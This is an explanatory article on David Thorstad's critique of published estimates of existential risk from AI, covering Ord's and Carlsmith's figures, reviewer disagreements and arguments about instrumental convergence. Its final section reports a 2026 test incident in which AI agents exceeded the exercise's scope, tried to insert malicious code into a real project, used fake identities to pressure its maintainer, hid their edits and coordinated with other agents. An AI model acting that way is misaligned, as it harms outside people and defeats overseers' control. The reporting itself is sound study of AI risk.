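# David Thorstad's critique of published estimates of existential risk from AI

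## The published estimates and Thorstad's series

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the best-known estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence are too high and rest on weak evidence. He makes this case in "Exaggerating the risks", a series on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, and in academic papers. The dispute centres on two estimates. Toby Ord put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 within a century, and Joe Carlsmith put it at about 5 percent by 2070, later raising his estimate to more than 10 percent.

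An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of such an event. In the episode *David Thorstad*, the hosts of the podcast Bio(un)ethical describe existential risks as threats that could permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future. Besides extinction, examples would include a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a permanent dystopia in which people have no control over what happens to them.

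Much of the writing on these risks comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists favour longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or in strong versions the most important one. If humanity could last for millions of years, a catastrophe this century would prevent all the later lives as well as end the present ones, so even a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe can look like an excellent use of money. The value of that reduction depends partly on how large the chance is to begin with. An AI system is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from what people intended or would want. AI ranks high among the dangers because of the worry that a misaligned system more capable than people could take permanent control of the future.

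### Ord's 1 in 10

*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, includes a table of his personal estimates of existential risk over the next 100 years. He puts the risk from climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and unaligned AI at 1 in 10. His total for all sources is 1 in 6, so AI accounts for more than half of it.

The AI figure is the product of two judgements, which Ord laid out in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Ord gives a chance of about 50 percent that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, Ord gives humanity an 80 percent chance of coming through with its future still in its own hands, which leaves a 20 percent chance of losing it:

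0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

For the 50 percent, Ord cites the typical AI expert's beliefs and surveys of the public, which give about the same figure. *The Precipice* describes the milestone as AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. For the 20 percent, Ord relies on argument rather than a survey. He reasons by analogy that humans control the planet because of their cognitive abilities, and that building something with greater abilities would take away what made them special. He adds that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so it seems hard to put the chance of success above 80 percent.

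Ord told 80,000 Hours that his 10 percent estimate for AI is an average over a broad range of possible values, and that estimates of big, uncertain risks are the ones that could change most with a little more evidence. In his view, someone who put the risk at 2 percent would not be saying anything very different, because a little evidence can move a person by a factor of five on so uncertain a question, and the sensible response would be much the same. In the caption to the table in *The Precipice*, he warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anything from about 3 percent to 30 percent. A factor of 3 is roughly half an order of magnitude, so he is in effect saying that the estimates are right to the nearest order of magnitude.

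MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found an uncertainty of only a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for such a topic, and also noticed that Ord never specifies in *The Precipice* exactly which AI catastrophes his 1 in 10 estimate covers. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual shift of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of AI by people, and it is unclear whether the estimate includes them. It does clearly include outcomes short of extinction. Ord thinks an AI that had gone badly wrong might well keep humans around as interesting objects, and he counts that as an existential catastrophe.

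Ord gave no new estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, explaining that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and that none had moved far. He thought the shift from game-playing agents to language models had helped in some ways and hurt in others. The new systems were not inherently agents and had absorbed a great deal about human values from text. He also thought that racing between the largest technology companies had made matters worse, while government attention had improved them.

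A more recent interview complicates this a little. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord's median date for "transformative AI" is 2038, with an 80 percent confidence interval from about three years to more than 100 years away. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. This puts most of the probability within a century, whereas *The Precipice* gave a 1 in 2 chance within a century for a milestone that sounds no harder to reach. Multiplying the higher chance by the old 1 in 5 gives a risk above 1 in 10. But Ord may also have become more hopeful about keeping control, and Wiblin's summary gives no new probability of catastrophe.

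### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith explains his estimate in far more detail. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises and assigns a probability to each. On this route, AI systems with goals of their own try to gain and keep power over people because power helps with most goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

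Carlsmith calls these systems APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The right-hand column below shows the chance that each row's premise and all earlier premises are true.

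| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
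| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. The probabilities can be multiplied because each one after the first is conditional on all the premises before it. The 40 percent for premise 5, for instance, is Carlsmith's probability that AI disempowers humanity given that APS systems exist, companies badly want them, safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith writes that "things are looking dire" at that point, though people might still respond effectively. A reader who wants to replace one of the numbers has to assume that the earlier premises are true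 before choosing a new one.

Carlsmith's reasons vary in depth. The first number comes from a personal forecast of AI progress that draws on other investigations at Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith does not argue for it in the report. The 20 percent of doubt on premise 2 reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems will be used for most work. Carlsmith had the most trouble with premise 3. It seems very hard to build a system that behaves well on every possible input, but it might not be so hard to build one that behaves well on the inputs it actually receives while people monitor and restrict it. Ordinary testing should also expose many bad systems before release, unless they hide their aims. On premise 4, Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, but doubts that every developer would heed them. Carlsmith admits to not having thought very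 much about the 95 percent on premise 6.

Carlsmith cautions readers not to put too much weight on the total. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises gave a range from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and the central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on Carlsmith's mood and the considerations in view. A shorter version with three premises (65 percent, 35 percent and 20 percent) also gives about 5 percent, though Carlsmith had already grown used to the longer one. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

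In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that the overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The report still shows the 2021 numbers beside each premise, so readers cannot tell which ones changed. Modest changes would be enough to push the estimate above 10 percent. For example, raising premises 3 and 5 alone from 40 to 60 percent takes the product to almost 12 percent.

Ord's 10 percent estimate covers a full century, while Carlsmith's original 5 percent covers about fifty years and only misaligned power-seeking, so the totals don't show that Ord was twice as worried. The estimates' structure is easier to compare. Once APS systems are feasible, Carlsmith's remaining five numbers multiply to about 8 percent, while Ord gives 20 percent for catastrophe once AI surpasses humanity. Carlsmith's total was lower because he thought catastrophe was less likely once the technology arrived,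 even though he gave it a higher chance of arriving, and in half the time.

### "Exaggerating the risks"

Thorstad's series covers much more than AI. *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2024) lists 17 parts as of December 2024. Part 1 is an introduction, Parts 2 to 5 cover climate change, Parts 6 to 8 cover Carlsmith's report, and Parts 9 to 17 cover biological risk. The posts on biological risk include replies to Ord and to William MacAskill, another leading philosopher of effective altruism, and two posts on whether language models make biological attacks more likely.

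The climate posts came first and set the method. In *Blog update*, an earlier progress report, Thorstad (2023) says that he found Ord's climate estimate undersupported in Part 2. In the next three parts, he goes through a long report on climate change by the researcher John Halstead, covering crop failure, heat stress, sea level rise, tipping points and runaway greenhouse effects, and concludes that large estimates of near-term existential risk from climate have no credible scientific basis. Ord says his estimate of 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from the thought that climate models are not good enough to rule out a mechanism nobody has found. Thorstad then turned to AI. Part 6 introduces Carlsmith's report with general remarks, Part 7 discusses instrumental convergence, and Part 8 concludes the discussion.

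Only three of the 17 posts are about AI, by far the largest risk in Ord's table. Thorstad did not want to give AI as much attention as effective altruists had been giving it, and by the end of 2024 thought that Thorstad's academic papers already covered most of the AI topics Thorstad felt comfortable speculating about. One paper disputes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and another disputes mathematical theorems about power-seeking. For 2025, Thorstad was considering posts on older scares, such as self-replicating nanobots, and on Petra Kosonen's argument that the failure of past risk predictions gives some reason to expect today's to fail too.

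The choice of format reflects Thorstad's general preference for academic work. He started the blog to discuss academic papers and books, complained in 2023 that he had drifted away from them, and rates the papers well above the posts. AI risk fits that preference badly because the two most prominent estimates appeared in a book for general readers and a research organisation's report.

Thorstad writes as a sympathetic outsider. The blog's stated purpose is to use academic research to drive positive change in and around effective altruism, and Thorstad dropped its first name, *Ineffective Altruism*, because it sounded harsher than intended. Thorstad accepts or leans towards several views that lead many people to longtermism: that outcomes determine what is right, that a world with more total wellbeing is better, and that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a smaller good that is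 certain. But Thorstad is not an effective altruist, rejects longtermism, and wants more time and money to go to pressing present problems. Because Thorstad shares so much of the moral theory behind longtermism, much of the disagreement is about evidence and arithmetic.

The community that Thorstad criticises has funded some of the critique. Thorstad worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre which researched how to do the most good, and has consulted for Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote the report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, paid for the work on power-seeking theorems, and Thorstad thanks it publicly. Any bias from these ties would probably soften the criticism.

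### Three claims to keep apart

Thorstad defends three claims that are easy to confuse: that an estimate is unsupported, that the true risk is low, and that reducing the risk is worth less than people think.

An estimate is unsupported if the evidence offered for it does not justify the number. The real chance could still be lower, the same, or higher. Most of Thorstad's detailed work on AI makes this kind of criticism. In the singularity paper, for example, he concludes that the hypothesis rests on undersupported growth assumptions, though it could still be true.

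Saying that the risk is low also requires either evidence of safety or a view about what probability to start from when evidence is thin. Climate risk estimates can draw on a large body of physical science, but nothing comparable exists for AI systems that nobody has built. Thorstad nonetheless doubts that humanity currently faces high levels of existential risk, and on reviewing Carlsmith's argument assigned a much lower probability than Carlsmith had. Ord, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that if AI surpasses people, the chance of losing control is between 5 and 95 percent, and that nobody is entitled to start near zero and demand proof. Two people could therefore agree about every flaw in an argument for AI risk and still assign very different probabilities.

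The value of reducing the risk is a separate question, because it depends on what the world gains. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that published calculations overstate this value because they focus on risk accumulated over the whole future when an intervention affects only a short period, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and neglect how populations actually grow and shrink. These criticisms don't require the risk to be small. In a companion paper, "High risk, low reward", Thorstad argues that across a range of assumptions a high level of risk makes reducing it less valuable, since people who survive one century's dangers would still have to face the next century's. This argument applies most strongly to readers who accept figures like Ord's.

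## Estimates based on judgement: are the figures well grounded?

### Climate change as a test case

Thorstad takes a published probability, asks what evidence its author offers for it, and compares it with the most detailed study of the same danger. He started with climate change because the evidence there is unusually easy to examine, and because Ord's widely cited estimate of 1 in 1,000 looked much too high to him. He compared it with Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism*, which grew out of research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and was meant to be the most complete treatment of climate change from a longtermist perspective. The report was a fair benchmark because Halstead had no reason to play down threats to the distant future. Thorstad found no support in it for a figure like Ord's.

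Deleting climate change from Ord's table would only lower his total from 16.7 percent to about 16.6 percent. Thorstad's criticism of the climate figure matters more for what it suggests about the other entries. Ord allowed for errors of a factor of 3, whereas Thorstad concluded from his climate posts that risk estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude. If Thorstad is right, Ord's margin of error was far too narrow in a case where good science allows a check. But Ord's climate figure is mainly an allowance for mechanisms nobody has found, while his AI figure comes from a positive argument about what a more capable system could do, so someone could reject the climate figure and still accept the argument about AI.

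The series never attacks Ord's 1 in 10 for AI directly. Part 2 is about Ord on climate. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, disputes Ord's view of engineered pandemics, including his worry that cheaper biotechnology greatly enlarges the pool of people with access to it, which could include someone who wants to kill everyone. The AI posts are about Carlsmith, so their objections apply to Ord's AI figure only by extension. Thorstad does reject Ord's total of 1 in 6. According to the hosts of Bio(un)ethical, he was reluctant to name a probability, but said that if he had to, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower. That is somewhere around 1 in 600 for all dangers combined, which is incompatible with 1 in 10 for AI alone.

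### Carlsmith's numbers, premise by premise

Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy before discussing it in Parts 6 to 8 of the series. Carlsmith published the reviewers' probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and they differ enormously. The table compares Thorstad's with those of Nate Soares, a much more pessimistic researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and with the medians from a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Soares's numbers come from his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and the superforecasters' come from *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023).

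| Premise (by 2070, given the premises above it) | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 0.1% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% | 95% |
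| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 0.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 69% |

Thorstad's six probabilities multiply to roughly 1 in 4.5 million. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from premises 3 and 5. Using Carlsmith's 40 percent for each of those premises, and keeping Thorstad's other four numbers, raises the product to 0.7 percent.

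On premise 1, Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be feasible, but he wanted a clearer account of what counts as planning and how much of the world a "strategically aware" system has to understand. This lack of clarity presumably helps explain the 20 percent on premise 2, since companies will pay for capable AI, but it is harder to say whether they will pay for planning in Carlsmith's sense if that sense is unclear. On premise 3, Thorstad wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that premises 3 and 4 both depend on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which nobody has established. On premise 5, he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. He accepted premise 6 almost completely. The 2026 paper mentions ways to deny it, such as holding that extra people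 do not make the world better, but does not pursue them.

The request for more argument is reasonable, but it does not justify an estimate of 0.1 percent. That estimate means Thorstad was 99.9 percent sure that safe systems would not be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, assuming that people can build such systems and badly want to. That confidence needs its own support. One commenter on the page of reviews laughed at the total. Another pointed out that very low probabilities are not wrong in principle, since there are millions of possible outcomes and most must be very unlikely, but still found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous.

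Another review with a low estimate, Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), argues against premise 5 in more detail. Its overall estimate is 0.5 percent, partly because a misaligned AI would have to operate among rivals. Aschenbrenner argued that competition already keeps powerful agents with bad aims, such as hostile states, in check. Other AI systems could help with defence, and governments could seize or bomb the data centres that a rogue system needs. Carlsmith replied that AI systems could hold one another in check while people lost out to all of them, just as chimpanzees have no say in how humans run the world even though no single human rules it. He also expected failures to be correlated, because if nobody knows how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Rivalry between AI systems therefore helps people only if people can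 remain competitive with whatever tools they can still trust. Aschenbrenner thought they would, Carlsmith thought they might not, and neither had much direct evidence.

### Implausible claims and dangers that are hard to examine

Thorstad also objects more generally, often saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. When the hosts of Bio(un)ethical asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said that he means implausible, and that disagreements about what is implausible mostly come from people's priors, the probabilities they hold before they look at the particular evidence. His own prior draws on base rates. Many species last for millions of years, and Thorstad could name only one mammal that a disease had wiped out, a rat confined to a single island. Humans are far more numerous and spread out, and can make vaccines.

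This is stronger evidence about pandemics than about AI. No species has built a machine more capable than itself, so there is no record of how often that ends badly, and a person's prior will depend on whether they start with Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees or with the rat.

The hosts also objected that true predictions can sound absurd. Nobody in 1750 could have given much evidence for moon landings or the eradication of smallpox. Thorstad agreed that some absurd-sounding predictions come true, but said that what matters is how often people mistake false ones for true ones. He thinks effective altruists do this often. He doesn't count their early warnings about pandemics and AI as successes, because the warnings he disputes were about pandemics and AI that would end humanity's future. He also recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,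 once feared self-replicating nanobots so much that he wanted to speed up the development of superhuman AI as the only defence, and later came to believe that such AI would kill everyone.

Thorstad uses the phrase "regression to the inscrutable" for a pattern in which effective altruists place "increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". As detailed study lowers the estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate, they shift their concern to future AI and engineered pandemics, which nobody can study in equal detail. The podcast's hosts suggested that this might be reasonable, because any large risk that remains must be one that researchers have not been able to rule out. Thorstad agreed that a remaining large risk would have to be of this kind, but he sees no independent reason to think that there is one. He takes each risk that proves smaller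 than feared as a reason to lower the estimates for the others.

The hosts compared this to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence of a book but writes in the preface that some of them must be wrong. If the author knows that one of 50 sentences is false, and has checked 49 and found them true, the fiftieth must be false. Without that knowledge, the 49 true sentences are a reason to trust the fiftieth. Thorstad thinks that people who move their worry from climate to AI are reasoning as if they knew that one of the risks on the list would lead to catastrophe.

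That is a good reply to anyone who starts from a high total risk and looks for threats to account for it, but Ord estimated the risk from AI separately and would have had no reason to raise it if climate change had turned out harmless. To argue from climate change to AI, Thorstad needs something that the two estimates share, such as a tendency among the people making them to overestimate danger. Carlsmith's report contains some evidence of such a tendency. He wrote that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it, and that very specific pictures of the future tend to be wrong. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities but admitted that this was difficult.

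Thorstad also questions putting numbers on such risks at all. On the podcast, he said that assigning a precise probability to every event has worked so well in many sciences that people now do it where it fits badly. Some philosophers prefer a range of probabilities when uncertainty is wide. When governments and oil companies look 50 or 100 years ahead, they often write scenarios and look for plans that would do tolerably well in all of them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, raises a similar worry about governments, which have to set priorities and cannot respond to every speculative danger.

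Carlsmith's modest defence of rough numbers is that they communicate better than phrases like "significant risk" and help people find out where they disagree. The reviews support the second claim, since without numbers it would be hard to see that Thorstad and Carlsmith roughly agree about premises 1 and 6 but differ by a factor of hundreds on premise 3. These benefits don't make the totals reliable, however, and Thorstad's 0.00002 percent is no better grounded than Carlsmith's 5 percent.

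### Multiplying the stages

Carlsmith's total is very sensitive to its least certain premises. Setting premises 3 and 5 at 10 percent each, and keeping his other numbers, gives about 0.3 percent. Setting both at 80 percent gives about 21 percent. A reader could defend either pair without contradicting any established fact, yet the results differ by a factor of 64. Setting premises 1 and 2 at 100 percent, with the rest unchanged, raises the total only to about 10 percent. Using a model that treats the inputs as uncertain, Bates similarly found in *Dissolving AI Risk* that whether alignment turns out to be easy is the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones.

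Soares thinks the multiplication makes Carlsmith's total much too low. He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to pick middling probabilities for each step. If each is about one half, an argument with *n* steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, so Soares suspects that the format produced it. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

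Soares argues that each later probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier stages have already happened. If several have, some common cause is probably driving events, and the later probabilities should then be close to 1. He also applied the same format to survival, supposing that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Moderate probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He used these figures to show that either side's conclusion looks unlikely if that side has to prove several things at once, not as his own estimates.

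Carlsmith answered that some claims really do require several things to happen. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thought his argument contained at least two or three separate claims however it was described: that the technology arrives, that aligning it is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. How soon AI arrives also seemed to him largely unrelated to how hard it is to align, so accepting a claim about one should raise the probability of a claim about the other only to a limited extent. He doubted that all three conditions in the survival argument were necessary, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

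Other reviewers found some truth in Soares's complaint. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought that asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, could bias everyone's estimates downwards. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, was surprised that his probabilities for the premises multiplied to only 0.4 percent, since he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. The superforecasters' overall median was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. That gap is in the direction Soares predicted, though the fallacy may not explain all of it, because an overall median need not equal the product of the medians for each step. Thorstad's total is low for a different reason. He gave two steps probabilities of half a percent or less,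 and his result depends on whether those figures are justified.

### What the forecasters thought

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's argument to 21 superforecasters. They first worked alone, then questioned one another as a team, and made their final updates in May 2023. Their estimate of 1 percent is closer to Thorstad's view than to Soares's, but their reasons differed from his. They gave premise 3 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and 580 times Thorstad's. Their doubts concerned the later steps, especially whether power-seeking systems could disempower everyone. They also gave only 40 percent to premise 6, which Carlsmith considers largely an ethical question on which forecasters have no special authority. Using his 95 percent for that premise would raise the product of their premise probabilities from 0.2 to about 0.5 percent.

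The superforecasters were more worried when asked about a longer period. They gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, arrives by 2070. If it does, they gave a 6 percent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute brought people concerned about AI together with sceptics. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups disagreed less over longer periods, so part of the disagreement about AI risk is about when the danger comes.

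Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record covers mostly short-term questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Thorstad doesn't defer to them either. On Bio(un)ethical, the hosts put some higher figures to him for existential risk this century: about 1 in 100 from superforecasters, about 1 in 20 from specialists, and between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7 from members of the public in the United States and China. He noted that superforecasters prove themselves on questions that resolve within six months to two years, which is little reason to trust them about the distant future.

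Thorstad answered that individual forecasts are scattered so widely that they look like noise, and that averaging noise exaggerates a tiny risk. If nine people say one in a million and the tenth says 10 percent, the average is 1 percent. This is a fair warning about means, but the median in that example is still one in a million. The superforecasters' 1 percent estimate for Carlsmith's argument is a median, so a single high forecast could not have produced it.

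In a tournament on existential risk that FRI ran in 2022, superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard benchmarks. AI experts came somewhat closer. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about AI in general, but their estimate of catastrophe is not necessarily too low by a similar amount, because most of their optimism did not depend on slow progress. They already gave premises 1 and 2 a combined probability of 72 percent, and raising that to 100 percent would only increase their estimate of catastrophe from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent.

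Fast progress would have to change the probabilities of the later premises to raise the estimate much further. It might do so, since rapid improvement would leave less time to notice and correct failures, which Carlsmith's report names as one of the main ways that correction could fail. But it could also provide better tools for alignment. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux, meaning that learning about it would have done little to bring the views of the concerned and the sceptical closer together. The sceptics cared more about whether AI systems would show harmful power-seeking and whether lethal new technologies would appear.

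### Would 1 percent be enough?

Ord and the philosopher Richard Chappell reply to critics of the high estimates by arguing that even a 1 percent risk would justify serious action. Price (2023) states the general rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If 1 percent is enough, an argument that lowers Ord's estimate from 10 percent to 2 percent does little to weaken the case for serious action.

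Thorstad accepts much of this. He told a reader of the series that even a 1 percent chance of literal extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own. He added that critics who want to resist the focus on existential risk should mostly try to show that the risk is a fair bit lower. This reasoning does not depend on longtermism. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, a 0.1 percent chance means 8 million, and a 0.00002 percent chance means fewer than 2,000.

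Thorstad has an answer that does not dispute the probability. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on poverty or disease, and on the podcast he compared such spending to a foundation in the 1930s locking its granary against the hungry for the sake of future people, without knowing what would help them. He also thinks that lobbying about extinction has provoked a backlash against rules on deepfakes and military AI. These are objections to particular projects, and they are stronger if nobody knows which projects would lower the risk. But they are weak reasons to ignore a 1 percent chance of extinction if something useful could be done about it.

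So Thorstad's usual criticism is not enough to answer the threshold reply. He needs positive reasons for an estimate well below 1 percent. For AI, that means defending numbers like his 0.1 percent for premise 3, where the superforecasters said 58 percent, and his 0.5 percent for premise 5, where they said 5 percent.

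## Arguments, theorems and observed behaviour: will AI systems seek power?

Thorstad's fullest case against premises 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument is his June 2026 paper on instrumental convergence. He had discussed the subject in the series in 2023, and a year later he raised five objections to mathematical arguments that AI systems will seek power in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024). In 2026 he kept two of these objections, added a new one, and also challenged a common informal argument.

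### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's leading statement of instrumental convergence, from 2012, moves from what would help agents with many different goals to what those agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad treats these as separate claims, as he had in Part 8 of the series, and adds a stronger one:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
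- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit. Goal Pursuit does not imply its catastrophic version either. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world, partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most people.

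Premise 4 of Carlsmith's argument, that some systems will seek power, relies directly on instrumental convergence. Premise 3 also relies on it, because safe systems are hard to build if almost any useful goal gives an agent a reason to want power. Ordinary Goal Pursuit might be enough for some harmful power-seeking, but premises 5 and 6 are about a permanent and catastrophic loss of control, so Thorstad thinks the whole argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

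This demands a little too much. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, while premise 4 is only about some of the systems that people deploy. Very few humans have tried to conquer the world, but if companies deployed millions of capable agents, it could take only a very small share of them trying to cause trouble.

The bank example also depends on Thorstad's scruples. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book about superintelligence, attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice, since an agent with strange goals could harm people simply because it gave their interests no weight. But even an agent without scruples has to weigh the drawbacks of seeking power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would be useful to most people, yet few of them try to become billionaires, since the money isn't worth the time and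 they would probably fail. Some people reply that gaining power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

### Do language models know better?

The informal argument that AI systems will lack the necessary scruples, which Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, has two premises. The first is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and the second is that misaligned agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument succeeds only if the systems care far too little about people losing control,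 or want something else enough to outweigh the loss.

There are reasons to expect some misalignment. Designers cannot write down everything they value, so they reward something simpler, and an agent can earn that reward without doing what they want. One agent that was supposed to water tomatoes was rewarded for having few visibly dry plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry plants. Goals can also generalise wrongly when circumstances change. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Designers may not notice such goals in a more capable system, because its inner workings are hard to interpret and it may have a reason to hide its goals.

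Thorstad accepts all this but points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone on Earth tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave the same task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He concludes that a system with this much moral understanding is much less likely to carry a badly worded goal to extremes, and that broad training reduces the ways goals can go wrong, much as experience does in people.

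This is a good reply to the picture of a brilliant machine that takes every instruction literally, but Thorstad's questions only tested what GPT-4o would say. In his 2024 working paper, he had distinguished understanding that an act is wrong from being motivated to avoid it. He had evidence that language models have much of that understanding, but on motivation he said only that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to lack it has to argue for that.

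### An attack on a real software project

A few weeks after Thorstad's paper, a much more capable model provided some evidence about motivation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

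In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left messages online offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

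Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, though AISI's staff had not told them to avoid it either. The staff had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, they had also misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

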